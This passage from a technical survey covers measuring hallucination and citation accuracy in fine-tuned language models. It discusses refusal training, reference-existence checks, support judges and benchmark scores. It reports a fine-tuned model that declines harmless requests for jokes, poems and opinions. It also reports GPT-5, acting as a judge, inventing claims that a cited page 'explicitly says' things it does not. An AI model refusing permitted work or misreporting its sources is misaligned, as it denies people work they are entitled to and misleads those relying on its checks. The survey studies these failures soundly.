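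The share of supported claims, which excludes refusals, rose by 20 points, but most of that rise comes from differences in which people the models wrote about. For the 248 people both models wrote about, the share of true claims rose by about 8 points. The standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (48.5% true), and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (56.3% true).

Declining the other requests was mostly sensible. For 224 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused to write about, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. One of them was Maja Jager, a Danish archer. The standard model described her as a Swedish pop singer and made 1 true claim and 21 false ones. Of the 252 people, the standard model was mostly right only about the Brazilian president Lula.

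Scoring with a penalty for each false claim compares the models more fairly than FActScore does. Recall Rewrite produced about 2,500 fewer supported claims than standard fine-tuning, but also about 7,000 fewer false ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a false claim is more than about 0.36 times the credit for a supported one. Almost anyone who wants reliable biographies would accept a penalty that large.

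The trade-off was less favourable on WildHalu, a set of 500 requests about a wider range of subjects, where 76.6% of the standard model's claims were already supported. Recall Rewrite raised that to 84.2% but lost about 1,900 supported claims to avoid 1,300 false ones, which is worthwhile only if avoiding a false claim matters at least about 1.5 times as much as keeping a true one. It refused 55 of the requests, including one about the blood thinner Lovenox on which all 21 of the standard model's claims were true. UNIT-cut did better than standard fine-tuning on WildHalu however true and false claims are weighted, with slightly more supported claims, fewer false ones and no refusals.

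It is also unclear how much of Recall Rewrite's gain comes from removing unknown facts and how much from the refusals in its training data. When Becker and colleagues used the same filter but cut the refusal examples from 302 to 100, the tuned model declined only 66 of the biographies, and its share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's.

Another of their experiments suggests that refusal examples aren't enough either. They trained three models on the same requests with the same 302 refusals, and varied only which factual claims stayed in the other answers. The model declined 214 biographies when trained with only known claims, 13 with equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and 4 with only unknown claims. Apparently the refusals had little effect when the rest of the data taught the model to state things it didn't know. The experiment used one base model and a small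 training set, and the answers also differed in length, but it's a good reason to check both the facts and the refusals in a training set before blaming or crediting either.

The Recall Rewrite model also became cautious about requests that need no facts. It declined 30 of the 541 instructions in a test of formatting and style, and most of those 30 were requests for jokes, poems or opinions. A test with only factual questions would not show this.

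### Repeated sampling

Finding evidence for thousands of claims is slow and costs money, so some researchers look for signs of hallucination in the model itself. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these methods reference-free. The simplest is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how much its answers agree. Semantic uncertainty, a refinement of this method, first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" don't count as a disagreement.

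Methods that compare a model's repeated answers to the same question can catch guesses. They would flag DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai without needing the true date. They are useful for choosing which claims a person should check first, and for subjects where evidence is hard to find.

Agreement scores can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Becker and colleagues' quizzes of Qwen3-4B-Base turned up several such errors. Asked which song contains a line from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", the model gave U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten answers. Asked what share of the universe's matter is dark matter, it gave 27% all ten times. The correct figure is about 85%; 27% is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. An agreement score would rate both answers as highly reliable.

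This is a particular problem after fine-tuning because SFT trains a model to give one answer with high probability. The tuned model may therefore agree with itself more often, whether or not that answer is true. If it disagrees with itself less than the starting model did, that doesn't show that it makes fewer false claims.

Asking a second model to judge from memory isn't a safe substitute for evidence either. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models on passages and answers, about half of them containing planted factual errors, and gave half a point for replying "uncertain". The best model scored about 84%, but most scored between 50% and 70%. Replying "uncertain" every time would have scored 50%.

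## Checking that a cited source exists

References that a model writes from memory are harder to check than citations to supplied passages or web pages, because the evaluator has to search the published literature for a work that may not exist.

### References written from memory

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the reference into authors, title, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent number that publishers register for an article).
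2. Look it up in several indexes. Crossref and OpenAlex cover scholarly work in general, PubMed covers medicine, and CourtListener covers US court cases.
3. Compare the title and authors with the closest records, allowing for small errors.
4. Pass whatever the indexes don't confirm to a person, or to a language model that can search the web.
5. Record the reference as real, fabricated or unverifiable.

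No single index is complete. When Naboulsi looked up the 40,840 citations in the post-training study, five indexes together confirmed only 21.7% of them. Court cases need separate treatment because academic indexes don't cover US case law, so a case missing from them could easily be real. Naboulsi recorded a case as unverifiable if it had no match in CourtListener either.

The threshold for matching titles needs to be calibrated. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scored the similarity of two titles by how many characters differ and accepted a match above 0.9, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. Only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references written by language models. The threshold wrongly rejected a real paper because the citing authors had shortened "Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning"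 to "ANNs using CBR", and it would accept an invented title that differs from a real one by a single word. Comparing the authors as well catches some of these invented references.

A check on court citations should match case names loosely and numbers exactly. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) accepts "466 U.S. 668" for Strickland v. Washington without the case name, but rejects "231 Ariz. 150" when the right page is 145. It accepts any citation that contains the correct one or is contained in it, so "466 U.S. 66" would also pass, although the page is wrong. Comparing the volume, series and page separately avoids this error.

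### Wrong details or a different work

Many references are partly right. Naboulsi asks whether the reference still identifies one real work. A real title with a wrong year, wrong venue or misspelled author counts as real. A real title with another paper's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists. A dead DOI is acceptable if the other details identify the work, but a DOI that leads to a different paper is not.

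Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, are stricter. They call a citation fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year conflicts with the record, with some leeway for how names are written and for preprints that later appeared in a journal. The title-only check in *GHOSTCITE* is more lenient than either:

| Reference | Naboulsi | Shi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
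| Real work, wrong venue | Real | Fake | Valid |
| Real work, dead DOI | Real | Fake | Valid |
| Real title, another paper's authors | Fabricated | Fake | Valid |
| No such title | Fabricated | Fake | Invalid |

If a tuned model stops inventing papers and starts citing real ones with the wrong venue, its score would improve greatly under Naboulsi's rule but not at all under the stricter rule. Naboulsi's rule is better for measuring fabrication because a reader can still find the work, but wrong details should be counted separately.

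### Why "not found" doesn't mean "fabricated"

Naboulsi compared the pipeline with hand labels on 50 citations. Database lookup alone agreed with the labels on 46% of them, and adding a judge that could search the web raised agreement to 96%. Only six of the 50 citations were fabricated, so calling every citation real would have scored 88%. The pipeline with the judge beat that baseline by four citations, which could be chance.

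A second check used 150 citations, chosen to include many more fabrications. The pipeline scored 71.9%, against 54.6% for calling everything real, after weighting for how Naboulsi had drawn the sample. This is much better evidence that the pipeline works, although one person did all the labelling. It also shows where the errors were:

- When the judge overruled the lookup and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45.
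- When the judge called a citation fabricated, it was right 48 times out of 60.
- When the lookup called a citation real, it was right only 12 times out of 20.

Naboulsi originally accepted the lookup's matches without sending them to the judge. When the judge checked 6,852 of them, it classified 26.8% as fabricated. That correction explains the gap between the two fabrication rates given earlier for post-trained models asked for citations. A sample of the matches therefore needs checking too.

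A "fabricated" verdict is also less likely to be right when fewer of the references are fabricated. When Xu and colleagues checked 400 model-written references that their software had rejected, 392 were invalid. They then ran the software on 2.2 million references in published papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants checked those by hand over about a month and found that 51.4% were valid, 19.4% were websites and other non-academic sources, and only 29.2% were invalid, including 603 that nobody could trace. If fine-tuning teaches a model to cite well, a larger share of its flagged references will be false alarms than before tuning.

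Some apparent fabrications come from the software that reads the references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined the estimate for AI survey papers in its first version and traced the apparent fabrications to text extraction errors. The software had joined identifiers to the words after them, lost the spaces in titles and read fragments of tables as references. People can also produce untraceable references without a model. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper, from before ChatGPT, that cites a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr", which does not appear anywhere in that conference's full proceedings.

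The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), estimates the overall rate of hallucinated references without labelling individual ones. The researchers searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and measured how far the share with no match had risen above its level before language models were widely used. They attributed the excess to hallucination. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

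Zhao and colleagues consider this estimate a lower bound because they looked only for titles that don't exist. However, it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports the estimate. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in the Lancet found only 4,046 fabricated citations in biomedical papers, but it verified references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, and an invented reference may have neither.

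An evaluator can run the checker on a few hundred references known to be real, from the same fields and years as the test questions. The share it fails to find is the not-found rate to expect from a model that invents no references.

### Language models as checkers

Asking a language model whether a reference is real, instead of searching the indexes, worked poorly in a test by Xu and colleagues. With web search switched on, 13 models averaged 38% accuracy on 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Guessing would have averaged 50%, so the result may reflect something unusual about these references as well as the models' weakness.

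Some newer models do much better. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested checkers on real and altered references, mostly from machine learning. Without search, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones. About 85% of such a checker's flags would be right if half of a model's references were fabricated, but only about 11% would be right if 2% were. Four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged more than 95% of all references, which made them useless as checkers. A similar model would therefore be a poor choice for checking the citations of a small model tuned on a local machine.

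Giving a language model search tools can make it wrongly flag more good references. With up to five database lookups per reference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 3.4 times as many as it did without them, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one index returned nothing. Kim and colleagues recommend calling a reference fabricated only if every source lacks it or the details actually conflict, and sending the rest for human review. They got their best results by running a rule-based lookup first and giving a language model only the uncertain cases. This caught 99% of bad references and wrongly flagged about 4% of good ones, but they had developed the lookup tool alongside the test, so it may do less well elsewhere.

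*CiteAudit* shows that a checker's error rate on artificial references may not carry over to natural ones. Shi and colleagues built one test from deliberately altered references and another from errors they found in real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 good references in the first test, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. Their own system, which combines web search, scholarly search and a judge, wrongly flagged 3.8% in the first test and 5.2% in the second. The safest test of a checker therefore uses references that the starting and tuned models wrote.

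Chen and colleagues tested 21 models without search on material from 1,000 US court opinions. No model scored above 7 out of 100 at listing the cases an opinion had cited. A real and relevant case scored nothing if the court hadn't cited it, so these scores don't measure how often the models fabricated cases. The models scored between 40 and 96 on tasks that involved checking citations, and Chen and colleagues conclude that verification is easier than recall. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.06 at recalling citations and 90.8 at verifying cases, well above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 70.4. The smaller model probably doesn't know more case law, so its high verification score may partly come from a habit of giving the same answer.

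### When the judge changes during a run

A judge that searches the web can also change partway through an evaluation. Naboulsi noticed that for a stretch of the run, the judge had recorded far more verdicts without doing any checking:

| Part of the run | Citations | No checking recorded | Called fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 36.9% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% |

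The mix of models, prompts and questions hardly differed between the three parts, so the judge must have changed. The verdicts didn't return to normal when the checking did, and Naboulsi couldn't establish why. Naboulsi then had the judge re-examine 250 citations from the first part with the same prompts. The verdict changed from unverifiable to fabricated for 29 citations and the other way for 3, so most of the shift came from citations that the judge had previously marked unverifiable.

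Naboulsi found no sign that the drift had distorted the comparison between training stages. Drift could distort the comparison if an evaluator judged all of the starting model's citations first and the tuned model's a week later. The evaluator could then mistake a 12-point rise for damage from fine-tuning. Evaluators can guard against this by judging both models' citations in mixed order, logging the time and the searches behind each verdict, and re-judging a fixed set of references at intervals. Naboulsi's records had no timestamps, so Naboulsi had only the order of the output file to work from.

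### Supplied passages and web links

In grounded answers, a few lines of code can check whether many of the cited sources exist. If the prompt contained five passages and the answer cites passage 6, the citation is invented. If the answer gives a web address, the code can compare it with the addresses the search step returned.

A dead link is more ambiguous, because the page may have existed once. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't. They set aside links that returned error 403, which means the site refused the request, because 99.7% of those were live in a real browser.

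By this test, 3% to 13% of the links from ten commercial systems were hallucinated. Counting hallucinated links separately from other failed links can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's deep research agent had more failed links than GPT-4o's search version (10.1% against 8.8%) but fewer hallucinated ones (3.5% against 8.8%), since all of GPT-4o's failed links were hallucinated. The archive doesn't have every page, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a link was hallucinated. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which uses much the same test, calls such links only "likely" hallucinated.

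A working link can also mislead if the page has changed since the model received it. The evaluator should save the text of each page as the model receives it, with the date, and judge the citation against that copy. If no copy was saved, the best substitute is an archived one from around the same date. With neither, the evaluator can't rule out that a claim missing from today's page was there when the model cited it.

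## Judging whether a source supports a claim

A citation can lead to a real source that doesn't support the claim. To check for support, a judge reads the claim alongside the cited text and applies the "according to" test. The share of claims that pass depends on the model being tested, the labels available to the judge, and how strictly the judge applies them.

### Full, partial, none and contradicted

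Most schemes use some or all of four labels, which the invented answer about the Ellwick bridge can illustrate:

- Full support: everything in the claim follows from the source. Sentence 3 says that Clara Voss designed the town library, and so does passage 4.
- Partial support: some of the claim follows and the rest is missing. Sentence 2 says that a flood closed the bridge for two years, and passage 3 describes the flood and the closure but not how long it lasted.
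- No support: nothing in the claim follows. Sentence 3 also cites passage 2, which covers only the bridge.
- Contradicted: the source conflicts with the claim, as passage 3 would if it gave the length of the closure as one year.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used the first three labels to score 45 systems at TREC, a yearly event where research teams run their systems on the same questions. It had no separate label for contradictions, so if passage 3 said one year, sentence 2 would still count as partly supported because it is right about the flood and the closure.

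Many tests allow only pass or fail. Onweller and colleagues fail a claim if the source contradicts it, doesn't contain it or leaves it uncertain, and the benchmark released with *MiniCheck* counts partial support as unsupported. Two labels are easier to apply than four, but they hide some changes. For example, a fine-tuned model could stop contradicting its sources but start adding small unsupported details, and its score could stay the same even though most readers would prefer the new mistakes.

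Other researchers use finer scales. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, rate each citation from 1 to 5 to separate outright invention from distortions such as a dropped qualifier or a reversed finding. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, also use five points, but merge 1 and 2 into "no support" and 4 and 5 into "full support". Their raters disagreed most often over whether to give a 1 or a 2, and merging those scores removes that disagreement.

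Whatever the scale, some kinds of claim need a rule in advance, most commonly claims with numbers. A judge's prompt usually includes an instruction to check that the figures in the claim match those in the source, but no rule for whether "about 9,000" matches 8,940. Software that compares figures strictly can do more harm than good. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checker in which one such rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

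Simple arithmetic normally counts as support. In one of *MiniCheck*'s training examples, a document says that a stadium in Tijuana held 1,500 spectators until a renovation doubled its capacity, and the claim that it holds 3,000 is labeled "supported". Rashkin and colleagues likewise let a reader work out George Harrison's age from two dates. A judge told to accept only stated facts would reject both claims.

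Scoring also needs a rule for hedges. If a source says a drug may reduce pain and the answer says it does, the lost qualifier counts as a distortion on Seo and colleagues' scale. On a pass-or-fail scale, the claim should fail, but a lenient judge will probably pass it. A claim more cautious than its source can usually pass.

Claims that need two sources together are the hardest for software to judge. Sentence 1 of the Ellwick answer says that Voss designed the bridge and that it opened in 1931. Passage 1 gives only the year, and passage 2 gives only the designer. Thakur and colleagues judged only the first passage cited for each sentence, so their method would rate this sentence as partially supported. A test that passes or fails each sentence-passage pair separately would fail both citations, even though the model cited the right passages. *MiniCheck* normally has the same weakness, since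 it passes a claim only if a single document supports all of it. Joining all the cited passages before judging, as Gao and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

In some fields, the location of the supporting text within the source also matters. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark of legal citations, counts a citation as false if the quotation is correct but appears on a different page from the one cited, an error that a test checking whole documents would miss.

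### Entailment models and small checkers

The cheapest automatic judges are small models that turn a claim and a source into a score between 0 and 1. They usually work in four steps:

1. Cut the source into windows short enough for the model to read.
2. Score each window on how likely it is to support the claim.
3. Keep the highest score.
4. Pass the claim if that score is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

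Gao and colleagues use the entailment model from TRUE, a 2022 project. The model has 11 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 million pairs of texts. The score is the probability it assigns to entailment.

*MiniCheck* compares checkers, including its own, on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people had checked against documents. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that passed every claim would score 50%, however many of the claims were supported.

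| Judge | Parameters | Window | Cost for 13,000 claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE's entailment model | 11 billion | 350 tokens | $7.39 | 61.0% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 500 words | $0.24 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, prompted | not published | whole document | $107 | 75.3% |

These prices and scores are from 2024, but the gap between the first two rows still matters because many citation tests rely on TRUE's model. That model scored 87% on a set of claims with sources of about 100 words, and 55% on two sets whose sources averaged more than 900 words. The sets also differ in other ways, so source length may not fully explain the lower score.

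Splitting a source into windows also causes errors. If the stadium's old capacity is in one window and the renovation is in the next, neither window alone supports the claim, so the highest score will be low. Overlapping windows help only when the two facts are close together.

*MiniCheck* does better mainly because of its training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then wrote a document containing all of these sentences. A second, nearly identical document left out one of the sentences and so no longer supported the claim. Training on such pairs teaches a model to check every part of a claim and to combine evidence from different sentences. Without these pairs, the same model scored 59.9%. In a small sample, about a fifth of the labels differed from the developers' own verdicts.

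The threshold matters more for some checkers than for others. Choosing the best threshold for each dataset raised MiniCheck-FT5's average by only 0.4 points, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1. An older checker, SummaC-CV, gained 9.2 points. The threshold for a checker like SummaC-CV should be set on a few hundred labelled examples outside the test set.

Newer small checkers reason before giving a verdict. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, against 77.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the reasoning model scored 64.7%, while MiniCheck scored 50%, no better than guessing. A good average on a mixed benchmark like LLM-AggreFact therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker will work in a specialised field.

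HHEM, a checker made by Vectara, is best known for a public ranking of how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. Hobbs and Hinson report that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. Newer models may add unsupported material more often, or HHEM may be less accurate on the summaries they write.

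### Prompting a language model

A general language model can act as a judge without special training. The evaluator gives it the claim, the source and a definition of each label, and asks for a verdict, often with a reason. Large models can read most web pages whole, but evaluators often shorten pages to save money. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters when checking whether it was on topic. That is probably enough to identify a topic, but in a support check, the judge would mark a claim unsupported if its evidence came after the cut.

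Judging several claims in one call is a safer way to save money. *MiniCheck* reports that giving GPT-4 a document and a whole summary, and asking for a verdict on every sentence, reduced the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 while accuracy stayed within a point. This works only if all the claims share a source.

A prompted judge often has no numerical threshold, so its strictness depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. The effect can be very large. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested judges on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact that people had labelled. These are four of the five:

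| Judge | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small checker | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

They then ran all five judges on the same answers from research assistants that cite scientific papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the judge. Most of the difference came from strict judges rejecting sound citations.

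Yet the judges for which Goo and colleagues had continuous scores were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones. They differed mainly in where they drew the line, and an evaluator can move that line. Goo and colleagues collect n citations that people have marked as unsupported, sort the judge's scores for them from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the k-th score, where

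k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 unsupported citations and α = 0.1, k is 90. Flagging every citation that scores at or below the 90th-lowest score will catch a new unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations resemble the 99, and it doesn't limit how many supported citations are also flagged. A model's unsupported citations may be subtler after fine-tuning, so the 99 should include some from the tuned model.

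### People as judges

Human verdicts are the usual standard for checking software that judges support, but people also make mistakes. At TREC, trained assessors labelled 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch, and GPT-4o labelled the same pairs. Their verdicts matched exactly on 56% of them. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for only 18% and often chose "partial support" instead.

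Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the first assessor disagreed. For pairs from the from-scratch group, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first assessor 31% of the time. Assessors overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o missed details at the end of a sentence, confused police with security specialists, and labelled passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the claim. One extra reader isn't enough to show which judge is better overall, but the result is a good reason not to treat a single person's label as the truth.

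For another set of pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may have come from assessors accepting a label they would not have chosen themselves. People checking a judge should therefore work without seeing its labels.

Agreement can be much higher. Seo and colleagues had three people label 200 examples for each of their measures. The judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed closely with the majority label (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was at least 0.79). Most citations in their data were either fully supported or entirely invented, which probably made them easier to judge than the partially supported ones that people disagreed about at TREC.

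The main limit on human judging is time. *MiniCheck* reports that its developers took an average of 1 minute 40 seconds per claim-source pair, mostly with sources of under 200 words. At that rate, 1,000 pairs would take one person about 28 hours, and longer sources would take more time. Human judging is therefore best kept to a sample large enough to measure the software's errors.

### How accurate the best judges are now

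LLM-AggreFact now has 29,320 test claims in 11 datasets. In November 2026, the best published average was 79.45% balanced accuracy, from a 27-billion-parameter model called nimble-v4-max. It is one of several new "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of generating text. A 9-billion-parameter version scored 77.8%, so a team with one good graphics card can run a judge nearly as accurate as the best.

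Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines three models, and it scored 79.51%. They report a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5%, so this is effectively a tie. Combining the models added little to the average score. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.0%, and one of its three models, a general-purpose one, scored 79.6% when prompted on its own.

Scores vary widely around the average. The leading systems score around 90% on short reasoning steps checked against Wikipedia, but only about 60% on answers to questions that experts wrote in their own fields. Scores are also lower on long sources. One decision model in Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 80% on sources under 200 words and 75% on those of 800 words or more. Systems are especially likely to accept a long summary with a single wrong detail. On one set of news summaries, that model caught 21 of 57 unsupported ones. The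 full system caught 33, partly because it read each summary one sentence at a time.

Two judges with similar average accuracy can also differ in how readily they accept claims. In the 2,992-claim sample, the same decision model accepted 89.5% of supported claims and rejected 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the general-purpose model accepted 79.7% and rejected 79.5%. If 80% of a model's citations were sound, the first judge would report about 78% and the second about 68%. Switching judges between the starting model and the tuned model could therefore create or erase a 10-point change.

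*AttributionBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark, also found the task very challenging. According to Onweller and colleagues, even a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored only 80% on the benchmark. That score is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above.

### Does a more expensive judge help?

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight prompted models on 624 pairs of claims and web pages. The pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, in which the researchers had altered about 60% of the claims. One altered claim was that the Taylor series is "a finite sum of terms", with a citation to an OpenStax calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim should be judged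 unsupported.

The eight judges' F1 scores on support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and all the 95% intervals overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive judge, scored highest and cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, which was the cheapest and scored lowest. Among the other six, price was a poor predictor of F1. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.72, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.67 at about eight times the price. Because all eight judged the same pairs, a pair-by-pair comparison might still find differences between them despite the overlapping intervals.

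F1 also conceals what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Only 115 of the 624 pairs were truly supported, and the published rates imply these counts for two of the cheaper judges:

| Judge | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 of 115 | about 71 of 509 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 of 115 | about 12 of 509 | 0.65 |

GPT-OSS-120B's main error was rejecting good citations, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted more bad citations than it rejected good ones. Leung and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem is judges rejecting good citations therefore doesn't hold for GPT-5.4-mini. The scores would also be higher on ordinary material. If the error rates stayed the same and half the claims were supported, GPT-5.4-mini's F1 would be about 0.84.

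The judges caught at least about 86% of even the subtlest alterations, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong person. However, people and models introduced those errors deliberately, and a fine-tuned model's own mistakes may be less clear-cut. Six models, including two of the eight judges, produced the correct labels, and a human reviewer checked every decision. The finding that a cheap judge can do well seems sound, but it doesn't show which one to use on another set of answers.

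### When the topic matches but the page doesn't

A judge model may accept a source because it is on the right subject, without checking whether it supports the claim. Verma (2026) tested for this in *Is this Citation on Point?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, using about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma altered some of them by substituting an unrelated case, substituting another case cited in the same document, or changing only the page number. The judge model saw the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, so it didn't have to search.

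| Alteration | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case from the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
| Wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The ranges cover 14 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Size and price again helped less than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest wrong pages in court opinions, but it also wrongly flagged the fewest valid citations (4%). More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's rate from 49% to 60%.

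The mistakes Verma examined were all made by GPT-5. In one, a court opinion quotes an earlier case as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the citation had been altered to point to a page of that case about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about context, which it doesn't. It invented a justification like this for about two thirds of the errors it accepted, so a judge model's explanation needs checking against the source before anyone relies on it.

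Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, which told the judge to look for the quoted words on the page and not to accept a page just because it covered the same topic. Every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations. In court opinions, GPT-4.1 went from catching 38% of the wrong pages to 66%, while the share of valid citations it rejected rose from 11% to 23%. At those new rates, if one citation in ten had the wrong page, about three quarters of the citations it flagged would be valid. Claude Opus 4.6 had a better tradeoff. It went from catching 37% of the wrong pages to 52%, and the share of valid citations it rejected rose by only one percentage point.

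Some apparent misses may have been correct, since a different page of the same case can also support the claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time. They disagreed too rarely for this to explain why the models missed around half of the wrong pages.

In 92% of GPT-5's misses that involved a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. A simple text search could have caught these. Software can check every quotation this way before a judge sees it, as long as it allows for differences in spacing and punctuation. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) extends the idea to medical answers by checking whether each claim has a quotation, whether the quotation is accurate, and whether it is enough to support the claim.

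### What these judges have found

In Onweller and colleagues' study of web research reports, working links to relevant pages often failed to support the claim. The size of that gap varied widely among the 14 models, as these five show:

| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
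| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The last two are open models, and they often failed to produce a cited report. Pixtral Large produced one for only 17% of the questions, so its 51.4% is based on very few reports. The study describes 130 questions, but the success rates for all 14 models are consistent with a total of 30, which would mean Pixtral Large produced only five cited reports.

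When the researchers raised the limit on search steps from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. If a tuned model searches more than the starting model, its share of supported claims could therefore fall for reasons that have little to do with how well it reads its sources.

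Seo and colleagues' test is much larger. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models that search the web, and judged 761,495 citations. Overall, 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. Onweller and colleagues broadly agree that the problem is common and varies widely between models. But they found that providers whose models cite more have less support per citation, while Seo and colleagues found that the failure rate fell from 35% to 28% as the number of citations in an answer rose. Neither study changed the number of citations while keeping everything else the same, so the cause remains unclear.

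Seo and colleagues could retrieve the pages for only 63% of citations, and many of the rest pointed to forums that block automated visitors. They therefore consider their failure rates a lower bound. Errors by their judge could also make the rates too high or too low.

Published rates for medical answers look worse, partly because they are measured per answer rather than per citation. *Verifiable by Construction* cites an earlier audit in which half or more of the answers were not fully supported. One bad citation fails a whole answer, so that figure can't be compared with a per-citation rate.

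Yeginbergen and colleagues asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to name a document and copy out the supporting passage after each claim. On questions from experts, Qwen scored 56 out of 100 for choosing the right documents and 6 for giving the right passages. The passage score rose to 28 when software replaced each inexact quotation with the closest text in the document, so inexact copying explains some of the gap. Even then, Qwen was much better at finding the right document than the right passage within it. A test that checks only which document a small model cites would miss most of this weakness, and so would a judge that accepts any passage on the same topic as the claim.

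## Computing citation scores

Citation scores are simple arithmetic on a judge's verdicts about what each source supports. Teams use different rules for that arithmetic, so the same answer with the same verdicts can get a "citation recall" of 0.50, 0.75 or 0.80. The usual starting point is ALCE, a benchmark Gao and colleagues released in 2023. *FineRef* (2026) still uses its scores on a 7-billion-parameter model, and Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, adapts them to summaries of several documents.

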